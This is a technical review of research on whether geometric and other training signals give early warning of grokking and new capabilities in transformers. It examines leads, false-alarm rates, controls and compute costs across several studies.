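A turn is easier to interpret if researchers know where the path is heading. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the in-context regression task in which the hidden rules come from a fixed set. This version has two known solutions. The network can learn ridge regression, which works for any rule, or it can specialise in the rules from its training set. Specialising gives a lower loss on the training rules but a higher loss on new ones.

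The researchers trained networks on sets of 1 to 32,768 rules, and on an unlimited supply of rules. They recorded each network's outputs on the same 512 sequences and fitted one set of components to all the runs. They then placed the two known solutions, which they had not used in the fit, in the same plane.

With an intermediate number of rules, the path bent towards the general solution and then turned towards the specialised one. The loss on new rules fell and then rose. The bend became stronger as the number of rules approached the threshold beyond which networks no longer specialise. A random walk can't explain this pattern, because it would turn in the same way whatever the number of rules. The two components explain only 27.5 per cent of the variance, but the researchers also used all of each network's outputs to calculate its distance from both solutions, a measure that doesn't depend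 on the components.

This is good evidence that a turn can reflect a real change in how a network solves its task, but not that it gives early warning, because Carroll and colleagues fitted the components to completed runs and had to know both solutions. They also dated the change of direction by the step at which the loss on new rules was lowest, but anyone monitoring training with access to new rules could track that loss instead.

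### How concentrated the path of the weights is

Xu applied principal component analysis to weights instead of outputs and measured the share of the variance that falls along the first component. A high share means the weights have moved along a nearly straight line. At each step, Xu used only the checkpoints up to that point, so later training could not affect the result.

On modular arithmetic, the first principal component held 68 to 83 per cent of the variance in the attention weights. Xu compared this with simulated random walks that had steps of the same length in random directions, and the real share was 5 to 20 standard deviations higher. In a long random walk with equally long steps, the first component already holds about 61 per cent of the variance, so the real runs would be only 7 to 22 percentage points higher. The number of standard deviations is large because the simulated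 walks barely differ from one another.

The comparison rules out a pure random walk but not one with drift, which weight decay causes. At Xu's settings, decay alone would shrink each initial weight by 63 per cent within 1,000 steps, moving the weights straight towards zero. A concentrated path may therefore partly reflect the strength of the decay, whether or not the network is about to grok. Xu gives the range of 68 to 83 per cent for the grokking runs in one place and for all 36 runs, including some that never grokked, in another. If the range does cover all 36, the share doesn't distinguish runs that grokked from runs that didn't.

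Xu also analysed short windows of ten recorded weight updates and measured the gap between the second and third eigenvalues, which is how far the second main direction of movement stands out from the third. The gap shrank before grokking in all 12 runs that grokked, by a factor of 40 on average, but in only one of 12 runs without weight decay. This separates the two groups much more clearly, although they again differ in a setting that Xu chose. The factor of 40 is measured from the gap's early peak to the grokking step, so it does not show when an alarm would have fired. It may also partly reflect smaller updates, because the gap depends on the square of their length. Dividing the length of every update by 6.3, without changing its direction, would shrink the gap by a factor of 40.

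The clearest lead, in a Dyck run, depends on how grokking is dated. The first component's share peaked at step 600 and then fell from about 87 per cent to about 52 per cent. Xu dates grokking in this run to step 2,900, which gives a lead of 2,300 steps, or 79 per cent. But in Xu's separate analysis with the same seed and learning rate, accuracy first reached 95 per cent at step 600, which would reduce the lead to zero. An alarm would have come after step 600, because the peak can be identified only once the share has started to fall.

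The peak at step 600 may be an artefact. Xu saved the weights every 200 steps, so only four sets were available by then, including the initial weights. The share starts at 100 per cent because two points always lie on a straight line. For a random walk with equal steps, it falls to 75 per cent with three points and 68 per cent with four, then approaches 61 per cent, so some early decline is normal. If Xu's curve starts at the fourth set, the peak may simply be its first value. The later fall to 52 per cent is harder to explain this way because it is well below the level for a random walk.

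On SCAN, by contrast, the share kept rising during and after grokking. Xu suggests that the part of the network that reads the command stabilises first, which allows the part that writes the actions to generalise, and that measuring both together hides any later spread in the second part. Measuring them separately would test this explanation.

The two preprints seem to disagree about the direction of the change for modular arithmetic. The earlier one describes the path becoming more concentrated as grokking progresses, while the later one lists arithmetic, like Dyck, as a task where the share falls before grokking. An alarm set to detect a fall would have missed grokking on SCAN, one set to detect a rise would have missed it on Dyck, and the results give no basis for choosing between them on a new task.

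## Testing whether a lead is real: controls, false alarms and simpler rivals

A researcher who studied only Dyck, or only SCAN, could have mistaken the change in the weights' path on that task for a general warning signal. To avoid this, researchers need a test that a false signal is likely to fail.

### From a frozen rule to a fair comparison

To test a lead, the researcher first sets the alarm rule on one group of runs, then applies it unchanged to another. Without this separation, a lead can appear by chance. If a researcher tries 20 independent combinations of signal and threshold, each with a 10 per cent chance of looking good by accident, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will.

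The second group must include runs that never make the transition, because only these can reveal false alarms. Ideally, these runs differ from the others only in their random seed. Otherwise, a signal could separate the two groups just by reflecting a setting such as weight decay.

A handful of such runs cannot rule out a high false-alarm rate. An alarm with a false-alarm rate f stays silent in n runs with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. After six runs without an alarm, f could still be as high as 39 per cent, because an alarm with that rate would stay silent in all six runs 5 per cent of the time. Bringing this upper limit below 5 per cent takes 59 runs without an alarm.

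Run length also matters, because a longer run has more chances for a false alarm. The comparison is fairest when the alarm has the same number of steps to fire in both groups.

The researcher then reports every lead, miss and late alarm, and compares the signal with a clock, an alarm that fires at the same step in every run. A clock's leads vary exactly as much as the transition steps do, so a signal helps predict when a transition will happen only if its leads vary less than the transition steps. The ILDR passes this test in Golwala's eight main runs, where its leads have a standard deviation of 250 steps, compared with about 470 for a clock. The commutator defect's scaling law does not show that the defect would pass, because a clock reproduces the same law.

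The last comparison is with simpler measurements, such as the loss on held-out data. A signal may predict a change better than elapsed training time does and still add no information beyond these measurements.

### When every record ends in a collapse

Ecologists lacked controls when they looked for warning signals in historical records. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this problem to a mistake in a 1968 California court case. The prosecutor had found someone who matched a description that supposedly fitted fewer than one person in 12 million. But the low chance that a random innocent person would match did not make this person equally unlikely to be innocent, because a search among millions of people may turn up several matches.

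Researchers also assemble collections of historical collapses by searching for them. Such a collection may mix systems that were losing stability with stable ones that collapsed by chance. Boettiger and Hastings simulated the second kind, using a population that recovers from small losses but dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, so there was no approaching tipping point to warn of. Random births and deaths still drove 266 of the simulated populations to collapse.

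They examined the period before each collapse, stopping while the population was still above the critical size. Many of these populations showed a strong upward trend in variance or autocorrelation, the standard signs of an approaching tipping point. Such trends were more common in the populations that collapsed than in the simulations as a whole.

The trends arose because a stable population collapses by chance only after an unusual series of losses in quick succession, which moves it steadily away from its normal size. Successive measurements then resemble each other and lie far from the average, so autocorrelation and variance both rise. These rises would have predicted collapse poorly, because a population in that position is still more likely to recover than to collapse.

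A researcher studying training can make a similar error by examining only the period just before accuracy reaches 95 per cent. Accuracy may already be rising by then, and the start of that rise can look like a separate warning.

Researchers who train networks can repeat a run with new seeds, whereas climate historians cannot rerun the past. Boettiger and Hastings point out that experiments with replicates avoid the fallacy. This protection depends on keeping all the replicates, including runs that failed to grok.

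Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, also criticise the standard significance test for Kendall's rank correlation, which is often used to show that a signal is rising. The test assumes independent measurements, but if each measurement averages over 1,000 steps and starts 100 steps after the previous one, consecutive measurements share 90 per cent of their data. With enough such measurements, the test will show a significant trend whether or not there is a real warning.

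They recommend reporting how often an alarm misses a transition and how often it fires falsely. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. If only one system exists, they suggest fitting two models, one of a stable system and one of a system losing stability, and simulating 500 records from each to estimate these error rates.

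### Forecasting the outputs with a linear model

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori report both false alarms and leads, so we can apply most of this test to their alarm. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 97. Every two steps, they recorded the log-probability the network gave the correct answer for each of 100 training examples, and summarised the values as 19 percentiles.

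For each period of 500 steps, they fitted a linear model that predicts the next measurements from the previous few. They then ran the model forward from the start of the period and measured how far its predictions were from the real values, relative to the size of those values. This error should be small while the outputs change in a simple, regular way and large while they reorganise. The alarm fires when the error exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive periods.

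The measurement takes little computing time. The networks trained on batches of about 1,882 examples, and a forward pass takes roughly a third of the computation of a full training step. Running 100 extra examples through the network every second step therefore adds about 1 per cent to the computation, not counting the linear fit. The alarm also needs no held-out answers. But it requires 1,000 steps of data, so dating the alarm to the start of the first period would add 1,000 steps to every lead, almost as much as the reported median lead.

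Wang and colleagues tested three versions of the rule on new seeds, with five runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Error above 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Error above 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | – |

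The first rule detects the transition in all five grokking runs, with the longest lead, but it also fires in almost all of the other 12 runs. A study of the grokking runs alone would miss this and favour the rule.

The middle rule, which Wang and colleagues chose, raises an alarm in four of the five grokking runs and six of the other 12, but the difference could be luck. If the ten alarms were assigned at random to ten of the 17 runs, at least four of the five grokking runs would receive one about 28 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent interval is 28 to 99.5 per cent for the detection rate and 21 to 79 per cent for the false-alarm rate.

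This comparison is somewhat biased against the alarm. In the runs that did not grok, it could fire falsely at any point in 6,000 steps, whereas grokking at the main setting came after about 3,400. If false alarms are equally likely at every step, a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent over 6,000 steps corresponds to about 32 per cent over 3,400.

On a second set of seeds, however, the chosen rule never fired, either in the five runs that grokked or in the 11 that did not. A rule that detected 80 per cent of transitions would miss all five only about once in 3,000 attempts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this set does not support their threshold.

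### Five leads behind the median

The reported interval for the median lead, 142 to 2,426 steps, comes from a bootstrap. This method draws many random samples from the runs, with repeats allowed, and calculates the median lead in each. The interval spans the middle 95 per cent of those medians.

With only four leads, the interval must run from the shortest to the longest. The recalculated median equals the shortest lead whenever that lead fills at least three of the four draws, which happens 5 per cent of the time, more than the 2.5 per cent that the method discards at each end. The same applies to the longest lead. The ends of the interval, 142 and 2,426 steps, are therefore the shortest and longest leads.

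A second interval, which includes the run with the late alarm, extends from −226 to 2,426 steps, with a median of 574. The two sets of figures imply that the five leads were about −226, 142, 574, 1,562 and 2,426 steps. These vary too widely for the median to help much with planning. After an alarm, a researcher could not tell whether grokking had already happened or was still 2,400 steps away.

At the main setting, the lead from an alarm at a fixed step would have varied far less than the lead from the spectral alarm. Nine runs with a weight decay of 1 reached 99 per cent accuracy at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361. An alarm at step 2,330 in each run would have had an average lead of 1,068 steps, the same as the spectral alarm's median lead. Choosing the step requires a few earlier runs with the same settings, as does choosing a good threshold for most signals.

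The clock would give a false alarm in every run that did not grok, but anyone who knew the weight decay could have prevented most of these. The runs with a decay of 1 or 2 generalised, so the 12 that did not were almost certainly trained with weaker decay or none. A rule using only the settings file and the clock could therefore have matched or beaten the spectral alarm in this experiment.

### What the norm adds to the same experiment

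The main ranking result is an AUROC of 0.93, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.00. This means that the grokking run had the higher score in about 56 of the 60 possible pairings of the five grokking runs with the 12 others. But the result depends on how the spectral error is converted into a score. When Wang and colleagues scored each run by its largest error, in the comparison described earlier, the ranking was no better than chance. One reason is that the error peaked highest in networks without weight decay, which did not grok in the time allowed. Their peak error averaged 0.78, compared with 0.63 at a weight decay of 1.

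In the same comparison, the weight norm and the change in the norm (AUROC 0.99) both ranked the runs almost perfectly, but the norm failed as a timed alarm. Wang and colleagues set the alarm thresholds on the seeds where their main rule had never fired, and they say a fair comparison would need a threshold adapted to each signal.

They also tested whether the spectral error marks periods when training is fragile. They disturbed the weights slightly at various points and tracked the effect on accuracy over the next 1,000 steps. With disturbances of 1 per cent, accuracy changed by 9.0 percentage points on average when the spectral error was high and by 2.9 when it was low.

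To check whether the norm could explain this, they sorted an enlarged set of 21 disturbed runs in two ways.

| Sorted by | Change in accuracy when high | Change in accuracy when low |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral error | 11.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Weight norm | 4.6 points | 11.2 points |

Wang and colleagues take the reversed order as a sign that the spectral error is not just a stand-in for the norm. But a low norm also identifies the fragile periods, with a ratio of 2.4 compared with 3.8 for the spectral error. The two signals move in opposite directions in these runs, so a rule based on a low norm would find many of the same periods without any extra passes through the network.

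Acting on the alarm did not reliably speed up grokking in one experiment by Wang and colleagues. They halved the learning rate when the alarm fired, and compared this with halving it at step 4,000 or at a random step. One of the ten runs that responded to the alarm failed to grok. Step 4,000 was a weak comparison because it came an average of 773 steps after grokking.

The alarm also transferred poorly. Its leads were shorter on modular multiplication, and it failed in some conditions on addition, including when the network trained on half of the table.

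### Measures that depend on the solution

The progress measures of Nanda and colleagues are hard to beat for timing because they track the mechanism that later produces the right answers. Sivasankar (2026) notes in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* that Barak and colleagues found similar hidden progress in networks that learn parity, where the answer depends on whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Sivasankar's measure requires less prior knowledge, since the researcher has to know the task's mathematical structure but not the circuit the network builds.

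For each hidden unit, Sivasankar averages its activation over all the inputs that share an answer. This gives one value per answer, and a Fourier transform finds the frequency that best describes how these values vary. Each unit in effect votes for a frequency. With R possible frequencies, the synchronisation score is

score = (share of votes for the most popular frequency − 1/R) ÷ (1 − 1/R)

The score is close to 0 if the votes are evenly spread and 1 if they are unanimous. For multiplication modulo 97, R is 48, so Sivasankar's threshold of 0.5 means that about 51 per cent of the units agree.

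The result depends on the order the researcher lists the answers in. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3, starting from exponent 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. If each number is replaced by its exponent, multiplication becomes addition. Multiplying 2 by 6 gives 5 modulo 7, and their exponents, 2 and 3, add up to 5, which is the exponent of 5. A network that multiplies by using this structure will show clean frequencies when its answers are listed in order of exponent, but not in ordinary numerical order.

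Sivasankar compared both orders on the same activations, with 20 seeds for multiplication modulo 97. In exponent order, the score reached the threshold and held it for 500 steps in 19 runs, 17 of them before grokking, and led grokking by 1,237 steps on average. In numerical order, it did so in 11 runs, only one of them before grokking, and lagged grokking by 1,327 steps on average. The same network can therefore seem to give an early or a late signal, depending on whether the researcher knows enough about the task to choose exponent order.

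These leads are measured from the first checkpoint above the threshold, but a live monitor would have had to wait another 500 steps to confirm each alarm. For multiplication modulo 113, the mean lead was 405 steps, so the confirmed alarm would have come about 95 steps after grokking on average.

Sivasankar also measured the score in untrained networks, which are a better baseline than random noise. On one task, combining permutations of five objects, the 95th percentile of scores was 0.08 for noise but 0.40 for untrained networks. Averaging over answers seems to create some order before the network has learned anything, and with a threshold based on noise, that order would have been mistaken for learning.

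### When memorisation gives a longer lead

Across nine tasks with 20 seeds each, 179 of Sivasankar's 180 runs grokked. In all 179, the network finished memorising its training data before it grokked, and on every task memorisation preceded grokking by longer, on average, than synchronisation did. Any quantity that changes when a network finishes memorising will therefore change before grokking, whether or not it is related to the general solution. The commutator defect may be such a quantity, because it can rise as the training gradients shrink.

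In all runs of a given task, memorisation occurred at the same checkpoint, so it served as a fixed time reference. Sivasankar's figures compare the synchronisation signal with this reference.

| Task | Standard deviation of the grokking step | Standard deviation of the synchronisation lead |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations of five objects | 1,142 | 1,518 |
| Multiplication modulo 59 | 613 | 1,356 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 549 | 1,110 |
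| Multiplication modulo 113 | 289 | 1,124 |
| Symmetries of a 16-sided polygon | 3,377 | 3,267 |

The leads varied more than the grokking steps in eight of the nine tasks. Adding the average lead to the synchronisation step would have given a worse forecast than predicting the average grokking step for every run. Within tasks, the rank correlation between synchronisation and grokking was only 0.18. Only one run failed to grok, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

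In an earlier version of the same preprint, Sivasankar called synchronisation a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of the circuit, but has since withdrawn both claims. The supposed causal test changed the weight decay after synchronisation but did not alter synchronisation itself. The original significance test also failed because its shuffled comparison data had almost no variation.

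### Measures from activations and the loss

Other rivals require no knowledge of the solution. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, track how groups of hidden units share information. They distinguish redundancy, which is information that several units each carry, from synergy, which is information available only from the units together. Whether two coin tosses match is an example of synergy, because one toss reveals nothing about the answer but both together determine it.

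Clauw and colleagues divided 250 hidden units into ten clusters and searched all 1,013 combinations of two or more clusters for those with the most synergy and the most redundancy. Each additional cluster roughly doubles the number of combinations, and they name scaling to larger networks as a limitation.

Networks that grokked had an early peak in synergy, while those that did not had lower synergy or a rapid drop. But the researchers produced the failures to grok by using extreme weight decay or different initial weights, so synergy may reflect those settings. They used five seeds per setting, reported no detection or false-alarm rates, and said the idea needs statistical tests.

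With weak weight decay, synergy peaked, fell, and then rose again as the network began to generalise. An alarm set off by the first peak would have been followed by a long period without progress. The held-out loss peaked at about the same time as synergy, so a researcher with held-out data might have seen the change without the search.

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) similarly reports that the held-out loss is highest just before grokking begins. The peak is identifiable only after the loss has started to fall, but this may still be well before accuracy changes. For example, if a network's probability for the correct answer rises from 0.001 to 0.1 while its probability for a wrong answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that example falls from 6.9 to 2.3, but the network still answers wrongly. Researchers who date grokking by accuracy should therefore check whether their signal also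 precedes the fall in held-out loss.

Early oscillations in the training loss, which Notsawo and colleagues studied, may be enough on their own to predict whether a network will grok. Measuring them takes no extra computation in the network and uses 4 per cent of a 10,000-step run. But Notsawo and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for new runs, and they note that large learning rates can increase oscillations without producing grokking.

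The loss curve also contains some of the geometry. Under gradient flow, its first two derivatives with respect to time are

rate of change of the loss = −|g|²

rate of change of that rate = 2 × g · (Hessian × g)

where g is the gradient. Dividing the second quantity by twice the size of the first gives the curvature along the gradient. If the loss is falling at a rate of 0.04 and its slope is increasing at a rate of 0.16, the curvature in that direction is 0.16 ÷ 0.08, or 2. Random batches and optimisers such as AdamW make this calculation unreliable in practice. Still, a curvature signal may partly repeat information that is already in the loss, especially if it mainly reflects the direction in which the network is moving.

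### Testing what a geometric signal adds

To find out whether a signal adds information, a researcher can compare forecasts made with and without it on new runs. A simpler check is the partial correlation, which measures how closely the signal's date S and the transition's date T are related after accounting for a rival's date L:

partial correlation = (r_ST − r_SL × r_LT) ÷ √[(1 − r_SL²) × (1 − r_LT²)]

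Here r_ST is the correlation between the first two dates, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Suppose a geometric signal has a correlation of 0.7 with the transition, and a threshold on the held-out loss has a correlation of 0.8. If the signal and the loss threshold have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the partial correlation is −0.08, so the signal adds almost nothing. If their correlation is 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.58, and the signal could improve the forecast. This calculation does not test whether the signal fires early enough to be useful.

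Any improvement in prediction also has to justify the computation it requires, which ranges from almost none for the weight norm to thousands of sampling steps for a single LLC estimate. With the computation needed for one such estimate, a researcher could evaluate the held-out loss many times, or train more networks to better estimate when the change usually happens.

Geometric signals have the clearest potential advantage when no suitable held-out test exists, because they need no test questions for the new ability. The alternatives in that situation are the training loss, the known settings and measures that take little compute, such as the spectral error. A fair trial would hide the held-out data from every method, use runs that differ only in their seed, and compare how well each method predicts which runs will make the transition and when.

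## What a consistent lead would give as early warning of new capabilities

Even if such a trial showed that a geometric signal preceded the transition in every run that had one, a developer training a large model would need more from the signal. It would have to be right often enough to justify a response, come early enough to leave time for one, and give some indication of which ability would appear. The measurement would also have to use little enough compute to repeat throughout training.

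### How often an alarm would be right

The share of alarms that are right depends on how common transitions are, as well as on the alarm itself. If b is the share of cases with a transition, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = d × b ÷ [d × b + f × (1 − b)]

The spectral alarm in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* went off in 4 of the 5 runs that grokked (a detection rate of 80 per cent) and in 6 of the 12 that did not (a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent), so 4 of its 10 alarms were correct.

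The transitions that concern a developer are probably rarer. Someone training a large model usually has only one run and needs to know whether a particular kind of ability will appear in the next stretch of training. Suppose this happens in 5 per cent of stretches. Of 1,000 stretches, 50 contain a transition. The alarm fires in 40 of those and in 475 of the other 950, so only 40 of the 515 alarms are correct, or about 8 per cent.

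The two rates come from whole runs of 6,000 steps, so they would not apply exactly to stretches of another length. But the calculation shows that false alarms are the main problem. Even with perfect detection, only about 10 in 100 alarms would be correct, and lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more.

| False-alarm rate | Alarms in 1,000 stretches | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 515 | 8 per cent |
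| 20 per cent | 230 | 17 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 135 | 30 per cent |
| 4.2 per cent | 80 | 50 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 50 | 81 per cent |

Suppose 5 per cent of cases contain a transition and the alarm detects 80 per cent of them. For at least half of all alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 4 per cent (0.8 × 0.05 / 0.95). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is this low, a researcher would need to test the alarm on about 70 cases without a transition and get no false alarms.

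A low share may be acceptable if responding to an alarm takes little work. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics* presents its alarm as a way to pick out periods for further inspection, and the obvious response is to run extra tests on the current checkpoint. At a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent, a developer who followed the alarm would test about half of all stretches and cover 80 per cent of the transitions. Testing the same number at random would cover about half of the transitions, and testing every stretch would cover all of them with about twice as many tests. An alarm this weak is therefore useful only if testing every stretch is impractical.

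### Enough time, on a model trained differently

In Howe's experiments, the alarm based on previous-token heads had a lead fraction of about 16 per cent. If an ability appeared on day 60 of a training run, the same fraction would give almost ten days' notice. The loss threshold, which fired 50 steps ahead in runs of about 6,500 steps, would give about 11 hours. Nobody has tested whether these fractions hold in runs that last for months. Confirming the alarm and testing the model would take some of that time, but a few hours would be enough to start saving checkpoints more often or to pause the run.

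The alarm must also work on a model trained with a different recipe, because developers rarely train the same model twice. Howe tested this on networks that grok when classifying images of handwritten digits. An alarm based on the weight norm gave useful warning in ordinary runs. When Howe held the norm at values where ordinary runs never generalise, the alarm's median lead fell to zero.

A forecaster that combined several signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps in ordinary runs but also failed in the altered ones. It relied partly on the norm to keep false alarms low, and the new recipe changed the norm. A simpler probe of what the network represented kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps but was more prone to false alarms. A developer may therefore have to choose between a method with few false alarms on familiar runs and one that still works on unfamiliar runs.

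Howe's alarm for induction performed better. Howe fixed the rule in advance, including a 300-step forecast window, and applied it once to a wider model and once to a new artificial language. Induction appeared within the window in 10 of 10 runs with the wider model and 9 of 10 with the new language, and there were no false alarms in six control runs. However, the lead changes with the learning rate and batch size, so no fixed window would suit every training setup.

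### Which ability is coming

A global geometric signal shows that something in the network is changing, but not what. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), who support using geometry to monitor training, acknowledge in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that measurements from singular learning theory "cannot by themselves say which computation a change in geometry reflects". After an alarm, a developer would have to test for every ability of concern, and could still miss one that had no test.

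Even a signal from a known part of the network can point to the wrong ability. In Howe's first artificial language, a previous-token head was useful only if the text contained repetition. Howe then designed a second one in which the previous token helped predict the next even without repetition. In ten runs that could not acquire induction, the alarm fired every time, because the networks had formed previous-token heads for another purpose.

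These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required a slight improvement in copying repeated text at the same evaluation. The combined rule raised no alarms in ten control runs in each language, and its median lead in the second language was 1,900 steps. Twenty runs without a false alarm are encouraging, but they are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 14 per cent. At that rate, if 5 per cent of stretches contained a transition, only about 27 in 100 alarms would be correct, even if the rule detected every transition.

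In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) measured geometry separately for each task. The main measure, RankMe, is the effective number of dimensions a network uses when it processes a set of examples. RankMe is 4 if four directions carry equal shares of the activity, but about 2.6 if one carries 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each. Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once, including sorting and multiplication. RankMe fell and then recovered before the networks learned any of the hard tasks.

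This result is weaker evidence about timing than it seems, because RankMe fell within the first 200 to 1,000 steps on every task in every network. At the middle level of difficulty, the networks took at least 2,600 steps to learn each hard task, so a fixed warning at step 1,000 would also have come before learning in these cases. False alarms are also hard to assess, because the networks learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and size, and Billa stopped one of the other two runs early.

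Billa also found a gap of about 49,000 steps between the change in RankMe and improvement on logical deduction in the language model Pythia-2.8B. There was no gap on easier tasks. The result needs repeating because it comes from one run and a test with only 26 questions. Anyone who can calculate RankMe for a task already has examples of it and could use them to test the model directly.

### Many transitions in one signal

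Small networks in grokking experiments learn one task, so a change in the whole network's geometry probably relates to that task. A language model learns many abilities at once, and their transitions may average out in a signal measured across the whole network.

Suppose that a model learns 1,000 abilities at random times over 100,000 steps, and each adds 1 to the LLC. The LLC then rises by about 10 every 1,000 steps, but this figure varies by about 3 by chance. A single new ability adds only 1, which is too little to distinguish from this variation. An ability that added 10 would stand out, but there is no reason to expect the abilities that matter most for safety to change the geometry most.

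Real language models can gain some abilities abruptly even while training as a whole proceeds smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. These abilities appear at different times in different seeds, as the model learns the attention patterns a task requires.

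Billa's comparison of measures is consistent with this. In the smallest network, the sharpness of each task's own loss changed before the network learned each hard task, but the signal was too noisy for monitoring. The LLC showed no distinct change until behaviour changed. However, Billa used very strong localisation in the LLC estimates, so the estimates may have missed changes in degeneracy.

Measuring each part of the network separately might reveal changes that the total doesn't show. Ji and colleagues tried this on all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model. They first disabled parts of the network and observed the effect, which identified 26 attention heads and other components that the model uses to close nested brackets. They then measured the Fisher trace of each of the model's 144 components. The Fisher trace is a form of curvature that measures how strongly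 small changes to a component's weights alter the model's predictions.

When a component's Fisher trace changed between two checkpoints, its importance to the task tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when each trace was compared with the typical component's importance instead of its own component's, so the trace was mostly following a trend across the whole model.

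A second measure, which counts the directions in which a component's weights are tightly constrained, was more specific to each component. For the 26 components of the bracket circuit, changes in this count had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in importance. Ji and colleagues suggest that these components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, a change the count cannot detect. All of these correlations compare changes over the same interval, so none is evidence of a lead.

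### Delayed generalisation in a language model

In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a practical language model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues used ten evenly spaced checkpoints from pretraining, the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

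They counted a piece of training text as memorised from the step when its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. They then grouped benchmark questions by the step from which the model always answered correctly, and matched these groups to training texts with similar content. The groups changed at very different times. They show four pairs for mathematics:

| Training text memorised by step | Answers consistently correct from step | Delay in steps |
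|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

These delays are approximate, because the checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart. The abrupt improvement in each group is also partly a result of the method, because questions are grouped by the step at which their answers become reliably correct, so each group's accuracy must reach 100 per cent at that step. The different timings still suggest that a large model has no single moment of grokking for a global alarm to predict.

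Li and colleagues then measured how many edits are needed to turn one text's sequence of experts into another's, and how smoothly the choice of experts changes from layer to layer. After the model had memorised a group of texts, their routes through the experts became more alike and smoother, even though the loss had levelled off. Across four subject areas, benchmark accuracy had correlations of −0.93 to −0.98 with the number of edits and 0.92 to 0.99 with smoothness. Its correlations with training loss ranged from −0.07 to 0.79.

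These figures do not show that the routes change first, because Li and colleagues calculated them only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. That leaves at most ten data points per subject. The number of training steps would probably correlate as strongly, since it has a perfect rank correlation with any score that rises at every checkpoint. A live monitor also could not apply the definition of memorised text during training, because that definition uses the loss at the final checkpoint.

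The routing measures could still save a developer work. They take almost no extra computation, whereas Li and colleagues had to train each checkpoint to follow instructions before running the benchmarks. But the routing measures summarise how the model processes text, not the geometry of its weights, and they apply only to mixture-of-experts models.

### The largest models measured, and the cost

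By 2026, researchers had tracked both the LLC and a form of sharpness through the training of models with about 7 billion parameters. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC at checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and compared it with how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by 0.5. The relationship was nearly linear over much of training, and the LLC explained 98 per cent of the variation after they excluded some checkpoints.

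This is some evidence that the estimates capture a real property of large models, although two quantities that both rise during training will often be correlated. Urdshals and colleagues list sensitivity to sampling settings and a probable gap between the estimates and the true LLC among their main limitations. Ji and colleagues found a related problem in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its usual size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate described a region well beyond the trained model's immediate surroundings.

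The computation needed to estimate the LLC depends mainly on the size of the sampling batches. If each estimate took 4,000 sampling steps, as in the two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues, measuring all 154 Pythia checkpoints would take 616,000 steps, compared with 143,000 for the training itself. With batches as large as those used in training, the measurements would therefore take more than four times as much computation as training did. Batches a hundredth of that size would reduce this to about 4 per cent of the training computation, but the estimates would be noisier.

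Sharpness is also harder to measure in large models than in small ones. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that the fast attention software used for large models often cannot compute second derivatives. The usual methods can also need hundreds of repetitions. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) calls computing the true Hessian spectrum infeasible for models with billions of parameters and instead uses an approximation, which closely followed the true sharpness of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. The Hessian trace needs less precision, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) estimates it every 4,000 steps of pretraining.

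Kalra and colleagues avoid second derivatives by trying different step lengths in the direction of the next training step until they find the shortest one that raises the loss. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by the learning rate that gives that step length, so if the loss starts to rise at a learning rate of 0.004, critical sharpness is 500. Each measurement takes five or six forward passes, which is roughly as much computation as two training steps if the batches are the same size. Measuring every 100 steps would therefore add about 2 per cent to the training computation.

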